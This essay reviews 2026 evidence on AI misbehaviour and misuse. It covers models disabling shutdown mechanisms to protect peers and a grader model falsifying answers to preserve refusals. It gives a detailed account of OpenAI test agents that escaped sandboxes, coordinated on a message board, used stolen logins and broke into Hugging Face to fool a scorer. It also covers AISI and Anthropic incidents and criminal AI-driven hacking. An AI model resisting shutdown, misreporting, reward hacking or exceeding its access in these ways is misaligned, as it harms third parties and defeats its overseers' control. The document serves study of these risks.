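Summerfield and colleagues argue that a frightening story can make an ordinary result look sinister. A model instructed to recommend one dessert and then given information that another is better may be inconsistent about which it recommends. A model instructed both to finish its work and to shut down may be inconsistent in the same way, but people describe this as resisting human control. To test whether a threat to a model's survival affects its behavior, researchers have to change that threat and keep everything else the same.

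For *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study at the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues built 11 environments in which a model could do something its operators would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommended discontinuing the AI. The first versions typically produced no misbehavior, so the researchers adjusted the environments. They then varied 12 features independently and collected over 600,000 responses from 23 models. Six of the features should matter to an agent that reasons strategically, including a threat of replacement, a goal conflict, and whether a person would review its actions. The other six, such as the date and the amount of irrelevant text, have no special role in the theory of instrumental convergence.

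The strategic and nonstrategic features explained the behavior about equally well. If a survival drive were growing with intelligence, we would expect the strategic features to matter more in more capable models, but they did not. More capable models did tend to be more sensitive to goal conflict, although this varied a lot between models. Some of the nonstrategic features were also direct instructions to avoid misbehavior, which should have a large effect on any model that follows instructions.

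Other experiments are harder to explain as models just being confused about their orders. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave a model a routine job that would lead to the shutdown of another AI, without asking it to protect that AI. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had worked together well, as Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when a peer was present and 1% when it was alone. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the team doesn't know why. A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the effect but found no significant difference between protecting an AI from shutdown and protecting a human employee from being fired. That makes loyalty among AI systems a less likely explanation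 than a general reluctance to harm a colleague, or a habit of playing the role of a loyal coworker.

The clearest sign that models act against their operators on purpose comes from a grading test by Lynch and colleagues. A model read transcripts in which Claude had refused, on moral grounds, to follow an operator's order, such as an order to help with mass surveillance. The model had to say whether Claude had followed the order, and the correct answer was always no. When the prompt said that developers would use "no" answers to train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong answer in 74.4% of calls, compared with 3.3% when the researchers reversed the consequences. The transcripts and the correct answer were the same, so the difference must come from the consequences stated in the prompt.

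Even this effect mostly disappeared when the instructions defined "following an order" more strictly, after which Opus 4.8 answered correctly 92.2% of the time. The effect was also much weaker in other companies' models, though the researchers had picked transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend. Opus 4.8 seemed to be protecting the willingness of AI systems to refuse harmful orders, rather than survival or power, but a model that falsified records for moral reasons would still be a problem for its operator.

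A commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post argues that it hardly matters whether a model has a lasting goal. If avoiding shutdown helps with almost any task, a model can work that out in each new session and act as though it had always wanted to survive. One of the researchers replies that the difference is crucial, because an operator who sets the goal for each session can also add a rule that allowing shutdown takes priority. The commenter doubts that anyone could write such rules for every harmful shortcut a model might find. A researcher on DeepMind's Gemini simulations has a similar worry about phrases that trigger bad behavior. The researcher considers a model that is too sensitive to such phrases effectively misaligned, because people will never manage to avoid them all.

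## What happened when AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to attack it. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorization.

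*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed account of the agents' behavior. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. OpenAI let them read the agents' messages and chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts.

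### Two months of warning signs

The behavior began on May 8, when OpenAI gave an agent in a training run a spreadsheet task that depended on documents stored on Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible. The agent tried to get online through Artifactory, a server that supplied agents with software packages, but failed. Four days later, an agent that needed a protein database file left a note on the same server asking any agent that had the file to upload it. The next day, another agent searched Hugging Face for the file using a stranger's login that was already exposed online.

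Other agents found the notes and added their own, until the server was working as a message board. By May 26, agents had used information from the board to reach the internet.

OpenAI's staff noticed some of this. One team saw agents using the board and going online in late May. On June 26, agents gained administrator control of the server, and an alert the next day led responders to the agents' hacking test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4, the agents' traffic crashed the server. OpenAI replaced the server, which wiped the messages. It also fixed the weaknesses it had found, and it restarted its hacking tests on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. OpenAI said that the leaders responsible for security incidents did not yet understand why it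 mattered that agents were communicating with one another.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified vulnerability and bring back a secret piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone. It switched off the usual filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

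ExploitGym's creators estimated that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible because the specified vulnerability gave no way to reach the flag. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

On the evening of July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible started a new message board on the replacement server and asked for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack.

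The agents worked out almost immediately how the test generated its flags, which gave them the right answer to any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an AI model would check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the specified vulnerability. Instead of just submitting the flags, they set out to learn how the scoring worked and how to fool it, which led them to break into a company. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI never ran such a check, so the agents could have gotten a perfect score by submitting the flags.

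Hugging Face seemed worth searching because it might hold records of other models taking the test. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face logins exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, it found a way to make the company's servers disclose private data. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in, and over 90% of the 533 agents already on the board soon took part. By the afternoon, agents could run their own commands on Hugging Face's systems, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several parts of them. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

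At about 1:30 a.m. on July 12, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13 and announced a security incident on July 16. OpenAI realized only on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, while investigating an alert about agents attacking its systems.

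### Why the agents joined in

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label the reasons in their chains of thought. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To get infrastructure or logins that agents could share | 66 |
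| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the program they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

When the model labeled each agent with one main reason, the label was the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or records for about 30%. In both cases, the agents were trying to get a passing score. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions. The researchers had no time to check the labels in detail, and they warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

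The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and carried on. The check for this awareness covered only 10 to 30 transcripts, but found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test.

Ethical objections occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen logins but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. When an agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to some data, a second agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the first agent obeyed. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting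 a human and none that tried to.

Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, apparently to fool the automated scorer more than any person.

### How reliable is the investigation?

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Nearly all their data came from July 7 to 13, so they did not examine the earlier training runs or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. They could not question the internal model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They also agreed not to investigate how the behavior arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which are two of the most important questions for anyone worried about superintelligence.

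OpenAI could remove non-public information from the researchers' report, and it removed some context about the internal model's training. The researchers say that, apart from the redactions they point out, nothing important to their conclusions is missing. They took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, but they admit they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. On the day both reports came out, Forlini (2026) also pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still had not disclosed some information.

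Another weakness is that the researchers relied on AI for most of their analysis of about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The researchers saw no sign that the model was lying to them, but doubt they would have noticed if it were. The message counts and the order of events are therefore more reliable than any claim about motives.

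### Other incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three organizations. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these models had not broken out of their test environment. They had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

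The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four runs that it was attacking a real company, and continued. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. It published the package, and fifteen real systems ran it. An internal research model broke into one company's application but stopped when it realized that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

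Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own and considers the cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That description is reasonable for a model that believed its targets were fake. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which knew the company was real and reasoned in only two of the four runs that the company must be part of the exercise.

In late July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in its own tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which the institute had deliberately given agents internet access. Agents took such action in ten runs, nine of the 43 with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure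 the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm and can't yet say to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

METR began collecting incidents for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* before any of this became public. It has since updated the collection, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. Of these, 18 came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents, and 2 from companies that wished to stay anonymous. In 25 cases the agent both exceeded its task and took some step to conceal it, and in 5 it might have fooled a user who looked more closely. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence.

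The list can't show how common such behavior is, because METR chose the most interesting cases from its tests and relied on what companies had published. It is also weak evidence that agents can't erase their tracks, since any that succeeded would be unlikely to appear on it. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* attributes the behavior to training that rewards models for convincing people that they have solved a problem. METR wants more direct evidence of causes and, according to The Decoder, has called on companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers examine the motives behind the most serious ones.

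In May, somebody published hundreds of malicious packages on RubyGems, a public library of software, to target its staff. Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* did not link the attack to AI agents. People carry out such attacks too, so this one shouldn't count as a rogue-agent incident without evidence that agents were involved.

### Did the agents behave as the superintelligence arguments predict?

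The Hugging Face attack is the best case for testing the premises, because investigators could read what the agents did and the reasons they gave. It has no bearing on whether AI could set off an intelligence explosion or whether a permanent loss of control would be a catastrophe. It fits the orthogonality thesis, since the agents combined great skill with the trivial aim of passing a test, and they rarely stopped when they recognized an ethical problem. But the thesis is about what is possible in principle, and few people doubted that a skilled system could behave badly.

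The attack is strong evidence of limited misalignment. The agents' instructions allowed only the specified vulnerability, and the agents discussed this rule at length while looking for ways around it. Nobody at OpenAI wanted them to attack another company. But Thorstad's distinction between being somewhat misaligned and being willing to disempower humanity still matters. These agents were willing to steal data for a test score, but some of them would not send an unwanted email. Nobody tested whether they would have seriously harmed people to pass.

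The incidents also fit instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to the same means. The agents sought internet access, other people's logins and computers outside their sandboxes because all of these might help with the task. However, the agents on the July message board were taking the same test, so their behavior can't show that this happens with very different goals. The events in May are better evidence. One agent had a spreadsheet to fill in and tried to get past its network restrictions. Another needed a protein file and turned to other agents for help.

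Survival, the most famous of the convergent means, mattered surprisingly little to the agents. Some volunteered for experiments likely to end their own runs, to provide information for the others. Coordinators recruited agents that had little time left or believed they had already spoiled their own score, and asked one whether it would accept "permadeath". An agent with a lot of time left hesitated, then reasoned that the sacrifice was rational because its own chances were probably near zero. The theory predicts this behavior for an agent that wants to continue only as a means to an end, because such an agent has no use for more time once it can no longer pass the test. A general drive to survive would have made recruitment much harder.

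Several things the agents did could suggest a longer-term goal. They created administrator accounts on OpenAI's server, left programs running to report on the scoring after the agents had finished, and passed notes to agents with more time. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found keys the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of the server.

The transcripts suggest that each agent was working on a test, and that the accounts, tools and keys remained after the agents that made them had stopped. Someone who saw only the server might well infer that a single intruder kept coming back for weeks. An intrusion can therefore persist even if no agent has a persistent goal, and ending every run does not stop it if the next agents can find what the last ones left.

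The agents showed no sign of holding back until they were stronger, as an AI planning a treacherous turn would. They broke rules in May, June and July, and explained what they were doing in reasoning that OpenAI could read. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but only rarely about hiding from people. The warnings failed mainly because people misjudged them.

That is only modest evidence against patient deception. The investigators found their main set of transcripts by searching for agents that had used the message board, so the set would not include an agent that avoided the board to look trustworthy. The events more closely match Bostrom's other version of the treacherous turn, in which a system's goal stays the same but its growing ability opens up more harmful ways of pursuing it. AI systems have cheated on tests for many years, but until recently they could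 not do it by breaking into another company's systems.

The agents did not come close to permanently overpowering anyone. When Hugging Face revoked their access, one of the remaining agents decided to wait for the service to recover, and another told the board that its login had stopped working. But the agents were not trying to hold on to Hugging Face's systems or damage them, so the attack doesn't show how much harm agents with these abilities could do.

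It does show that hundreds of agents can work together without human direction, which is relevant to versions of the argument in which many AI systems seize power together. One coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and some agents began signing their messages cryptographically to guard against impersonation. But one agent announced a risky step and allowed only about 40 seconds for objections, and others overwrote each other's work. In four days, the group never discovered that the check it was trying to defeat did not exist.

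### Reward hacking at scale

The incident can be read more simply as reward hacking by a very large number of capable agents. OpenAI largely explains it this way, attributing it to impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their assignments. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, similarly says in Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

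OpenAI's training records support this reading. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which the site did not allow. It took control of the computer it was running on, changed the time and again succeeded. OpenAI found that such probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the internal model. The model had also trained during the weeks when the first message board and its route to the internet were available. By July, training had already rewarded similar behavior, so the model did not have to work out from first principles that access is useful.

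Reward hacking does not fully explain why agents gave up their own chances in order to help others, since an agent pursuing only its own score gains nothing by doing so. OpenAI says it had trained the models to cooperate through an official tool, and that the habit carried over to channels they found themselves. This is plausible, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate it.

Some agents' reasoning included a goal of gaining general capabilities that might be useful to the group, which was the closest they came to an aim beyond the score. Agents often joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help, in case they found something worth sharing. This resembles, on a small scale, the general habit of seeking power that Amodei describes. But the other agents mostly needed help with the same test, and the transcripts contain no sign that the group planned to use its new access after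 the test.

If the plainer reading is right, agents should behave much better when their tasks are possible and their instructions are clear. The evidence is encouraging but incomplete. In preliminary experiments with a test OpenAI built after the incident, agents attacked systems outside their task less than 1% as often when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. In AISI's exercise, a faulty prompt led some agents to conclude that they could succeed only by going beyond the task. But agents also went beyond the task in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve it as intended.

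## Is the nearer danger the AI's own goals or the people who use it?

The skills that OpenAI's agents used against Hugging Face would have been just as useful to a criminal. Some writers conclude that such skills are dangerous whether an AI or a person directs them, and that people who worry about superintelligence spend too much time on the goals an AI might have. If these writers are right, human attackers are the more urgent threat, because they already have goals and lack only the means to achieve them.

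### Why a superintelligence might add little risk

Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, makes the boldest version of this argument. Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, separates an intelligence, which he calls a central system, from the peripheral systems through which it affects the world, such as weapons, laboratories and communications. He argues that an intelligence with no peripheral systems is harmless, however clever, while a fairly ordinary one can be catastrophic if it controls the right ones. His example is Stalin, who was not superintelligent but was able to kill a million people in two years through the Soviet security apparatus, which he could not have done in Switzerland.

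People can already reach some of the most dangerous systems, and software makes this easier. Sotos calls a program a savant if it greatly exceeds human ability in only one or a few domains, as a pocket calculator does. He reasons that a biology savant must come before a superintelligence, which would have to excel at biology and many other things. A malicious person could then use the savant to design a plague before any superintelligence could.

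He supports this with a calculation. Suppose *N* people can each end civilization, act independently, and have the same small probability *P* of doing so in any given year. The chance that civilization survives for *y* years is (1 − *P*)^(*Ny*). That chance falls to one half after about 0.69/(*NP*) years, which is civilization's median lifetime. For 3,000 molecular biologists, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year, the median lifetime is 231 years.

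Adding a superintelligence exactly as dangerous as one of the biologists raises the number of actors from 3,000 to 3,001 and shortens the median lifetime by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median would already be down to 23 years, and adding the superintelligence would shorten it by less than seven hours.

The answer depends heavily on the assumption that a superintelligence is no more dangerous than one biologist. Sotos also considers a far deadlier machine, with a 5% chance of ending civilization each year. He compares it to giving 50,000 more people the ability to end civilization, and thinks that 50,000 people will probably have that ability before such a machine exists. The table below shows the results of his formula for the deadlier machine.

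| People able to end civilization | Median lifetime without the machine | Median lifetime with it |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 231 years | 13 years |
| 30,000 | 23 years | 8.5 years |
| 180,000 | 3.9 years | 3.0 years |

The machine makes little difference only in the last row, where people are about to destroy civilization anyway. Sotos got the figure of 180,000 by counting everyone who published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each of them had had a one-in-a-million chance of destroying civilization every year since then, it would have had only about a 14% chance of lasting until now. Its survival is mild evidence that the danger has been lower than that, though Sotos worries mainly about how the number of people with this ability will grow.

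He also describes a ceiling on the risk a superintelligence could add. If people had a 99% chance of ending civilization within 20 years, a superintelligence could add at most one percentage point. But if governments took his advice and reduced the human risk to 10%, a superintelligence could add up to 90 points. His argument supports dealing with human attackers first, but the more governments reduce that risk, the larger superintelligence's share of the remaining risk would be.

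The model also leaves out things a machine could do that a biologist could not. Sotos counts only the collapse of civilization or human extinction, whereas Carlsmith's argument is mainly about AI systems taking power permanently. A lone attacker with a deadly microbe might kill many people but could not govern the survivors. A superintelligence could also run as thousands of copies, or help thousands of people who would otherwise have failed, so it would not necessarily be just one more independent actor.

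Sotos's practical advice to secure laboratories and weapons is sound despite most of these objections. It works against human attackers now, and it might work against a superintelligence later. Even a brilliant plan could require physical things that do not exist yet, such as billions of doses of a virus, and people could use the delay to stop it. He accepts that a superintelligence might invent new means of destruction, but it wouldn't need to if people had left the old ones unsecured.

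### Nielsen on power and control

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, takes artificial superintelligence (ASI) more seriously than Sotos does, but agrees that its goals are not the fundamental problem. He starts from Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that there may be some cheap, easily made technology capable of ending humanity. Nielsen calls this a "recipe for ruin". Nobody knows of one today, but a superintelligence that sped up science might find one that people would otherwise have taken centuries to discover. The result could be equally bad whether a person or the machine used it.

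Few people would want to use a recipe for ruin, but Nielsen's example of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows that some would. In the 1990s, its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. According to one historian, police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens. It lacked the competence to achieve its aim, and Nielsen fears that ASI would supply that competence.

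Nielsen doesn't deny that an ASI could go rogue, and he doesn't claim that misuse is the only danger. But he thinks treating loss of control as the central issue has led to two mistakes. People who find rogue machines implausible dismiss existential risk altogether, and many who find them plausible go to work on alignment. In his view, alignment research makes AI easier to sell and so brings dangerous capabilities sooner. It also doesn't stop somebody else from building a similar system without the restrictions. He doubts, for instance, that armed forces would accept a model that withholds dangerous knowledge.

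This is a good argument that alignment is not enough, but a weaker one that control is secondary, because either problem could be fatal even if people had solved the other. Suppose a government kept the only superintelligence in a guarded building and let ten trustworthy people use it. If the machine did what they asked, the danger would depend on those ten people, but choosing them carefully would achieve very little if it pursued something else. Conversely, a perfectly obedient machine would be no protection if a terrorist had one too.

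Nielsen's argument also requires a technology that humanity could not recover from, and hacking alone is probably not one. Evidence that AI can hack supports his claim that AI gives power to whoever directs it, but does much less to show whether the world is vulnerable in his sense.

### How well can AI hack?

The UK AI Security Institute provides some of the best independent evidence. It reports that no model could complete its expert-level security tasks before April 2025, but a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. Those tasks test single skills, so the institute also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average.

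A later version of the same model finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The UK AI Security Institute makes clear that these networks were small and had no defenders, and that the model began with access to them. The results show that a model can sustain a long attack by itself, but not that it can break into a well-defended company and stay unnoticed.

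Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser "when directed by a user". Skeptics thought the company was exaggerating the model's importance. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions their point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks. GPT-5.5's similar results make Mythos Preview less exceptional, but they don't make it any less capable.

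A later OpenAI model went further. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level of its safety framework. A model can reach this level in either of two ways:

- It finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develops working exploits for them, without human help.
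- It devises and carries out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

By September 1, OpenAI had more evidence, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that Astra does meet the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

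Neither condition depends on where the goal comes from, so OpenAI plans both for malicious people using the model to cause serious harm and for the model causing it through unauthorized actions of its own. The model could take such actions even while OpenAI is still developing it.

Astra's release also gives some support to Nielsen's complaint about alignment. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. Astra then refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI judged that it could release the model, so better safeguards helped bring a more dangerous capability to market. Outsiders can't know whether OpenAI would have held Astra back indefinitely without them.

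The most recent evidence is about mathematics. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature method, and on a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. They say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public, and they are withholding their methods.

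These weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing them means replacing the affected methods with newer ones that do not share them, whereas a software company can usually fix a bug with an update. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected this to take several years for their own systems, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who called the discovery new and valid. Whitehouse does not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and described it as a matter for national security. This is an exception to the idea that capability is dangerous whoever directs it, because apparently only governments can carry out some attacks. The companies are also adding safeguards to stop their internal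 models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. That seems wise, since a model that has found a weakness once can probably find it again.

### How soon can anyone have these abilities?

A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch how customers use it and ban those who misuse it. It loses this control over an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Users can also undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, and nobody can recall copies that have already been downloaded.

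The best open-weight models are only months behind closed models in hacking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that they matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The leading open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the simulated 32-step attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5. A full attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with either Claude model.

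CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, also judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking ability, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so the two estimates do not show that the gap has widened since July.

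If open models continue to lag by six to seven months, then by about April 2027 anyone will be able to download a model with the abilities that OpenAI described in September. AISI warns against assuming this, because its results don't show whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, are not counting on a long delay. Uren (2026), in the security newsletter Seriously Risky Business, reads their June call to action as accepting that nobody can now restrict offensive AI to benign users.

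Sotos's picture of savant software fits this history poorly. The models that became good at hacking are general-purpose systems that also write invoices and summarize emails, and they run as agents. A pocket calculator can help a criminal but will never attack anyone by itself, whereas a current AI model can be a criminal's tool in one setting and a rogue agent in another. The question of AI's own behavior therefore can't wait until all the dangerous tools have been dealt with.

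### What have people done with AI?

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the best-known case of AI-assisted espionage, from September 2025, to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude. The company estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work. Some security experts doubted the figure, partly because Anthropic had published little that outsiders could check.

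Even if the figure is accurate, a high degree of automation is evidence of the AI's capability, but doesn't show whether the AI had goals of its own. Suppose an agent carries out 900 routine steps and a person carries out 100, including choosing the victim and deciding what to steal. The agent has done 90% of the steps, but the person has made every decision that determines what the attack is for.

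Anthropic has since published many more cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking operations the report describes, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

One Russian-speaking group spied on more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. When security products detected the group's malware, its AI agents rewrote the code until it was no longer detected. The human operator stepped in mainly to improve the agents' instructions. Anthropic argues that this reverses an old advantage for defenders, who could once slow an attacker for a while with each new detection.

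Criminals broke into one software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Anthropic suspects the criminals belong to ShinyHunters, a network known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. A single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media organizations and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Anthropic also identified two undergraduates in a Chinese-speaking espionage group that targeted about 50 organizations. The group's search for new software flaws continued while its members were away.

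A few years ago, an investigator might have taken a campaign on this scale as a sign of a government or a large gang. Anthropic thinks an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable clue to who is behind it. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues made a similar prediction, that AI would let attackers do more with the same resources.

Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and says they are not typical. It can see what people do with Claude but not what they do with an open-weight model on their own computers, and it cannot observe how the same attackers would have managed without AI. The report therefore shows that serious misuse happens, but not how common it is or how much of the damage is due to AI.

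There is less evidence on biology, Sotos's main concern. WDBO, a US radio station, highlighted a case from Anthropic's report in which someone asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful, so the risk is not purely hypothetical. But Sotos's formula requires the number of people who could carry out such a plan and how likely each is to try, and no collection of misuse cases provides either.

### How do human-directed and rogue attackers differ?

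People have deliberately used AI to steal from and spy on many organizations. Rogue agents have broken into far fewer, mostly because of accidents in how people set up tests, and with much less documented harm. On this evidence, the people who use AI are the nearer danger, but the two kinds of attacker differ in ways that could change the comparison.

| | People directing AI agents | Rogue agents in the 2026 incidents |
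|---|---|---|
| Motive | Money, intelligence or politics | Mostly completing a task or passing a test |
| Persistence | A campaign continues until its operators give up or somebody stops them | Each run ends, but later agents can use what it leaves behind |
| Deterrence | Arrest or retaliation, for attackers within reach | No fear of prison, but developers can retrain the model |
| Scale | Depends on how much AI the attackers can buy or steal | Depends on how many agents the developer is running |

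Knowing attackers' motives helps defenders predict who will attack them. A bank expects thieves, and a drone manufacturer can expect spies. Hugging Face had little reason to expect hundreds of agents looking for help with a test. A rogue agent may choose a victim that no criminal would bother with, because what it needs depends on a task the victim has never heard of. But an agent whose only goal is to pass a test has no use for a ransom, whereas the ShinyHunters affiliates put stolen records on a public website to make one victim pay.

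The usual human motives also limit the harm. An extortionist needs victims who can still pay, and a government that spies through a network generally wants the network to keep running. Aum Shinrikyo was an exception, but most human attackers have a stake in the world carrying on. A superintelligence with its own goals might have no such stake, which is the best reason to think it would add a kind of risk that human attackers do not. None of the 2026 incidents tested this, because the agents were not trying to destroy anything on a large scale.

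Both human-directed agents and agents acting on their own can carry work from one session to the next. The Chinese-speaking group's agents saved their target lists, stolen logins and instructions so that each session could continue from the last. The agents in OpenAI's tests did something similar without a human plan, by leaving notes and keys on a shared server. The main difference is that human operators keep their goals after defenders respond, and can open new accounts or switch to stolen ones to pursue them, while a rogue agent's motive may disappear when its task ends.

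Deterrence works badly against both people who misuse AI and AI agents with their own goals. Police in Europe cannot easily arrest a Russian intelligence officer. The agents in the July attack expected to be disqualified for cheating and responded by trying to fool the scorer, so threatening an agent with a worse score may teach it to hide its cheating.

Developers can, however, change a model in a way that nobody can change a criminal. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking test the agents had been taking, and gave models a chance to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried to break in during 56% of trials, while Astra, within a few months, never did. Astra does not behave better in every setting, as the UK AI Security Institute's supply-chain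 simulations showed, but no police force could expect to reduce crime that much in so little time.

The scale of a human-directed attack now depends less on how many skilled people the attacker can hire and more on access to AI. Criminals steal that access by taking the digital keys that companies use to pay for AI services, then run attacks at the victim's expense and under the victim's name. According to Anthropic, the French-speaking activist ran an entire month-long campaign this way.

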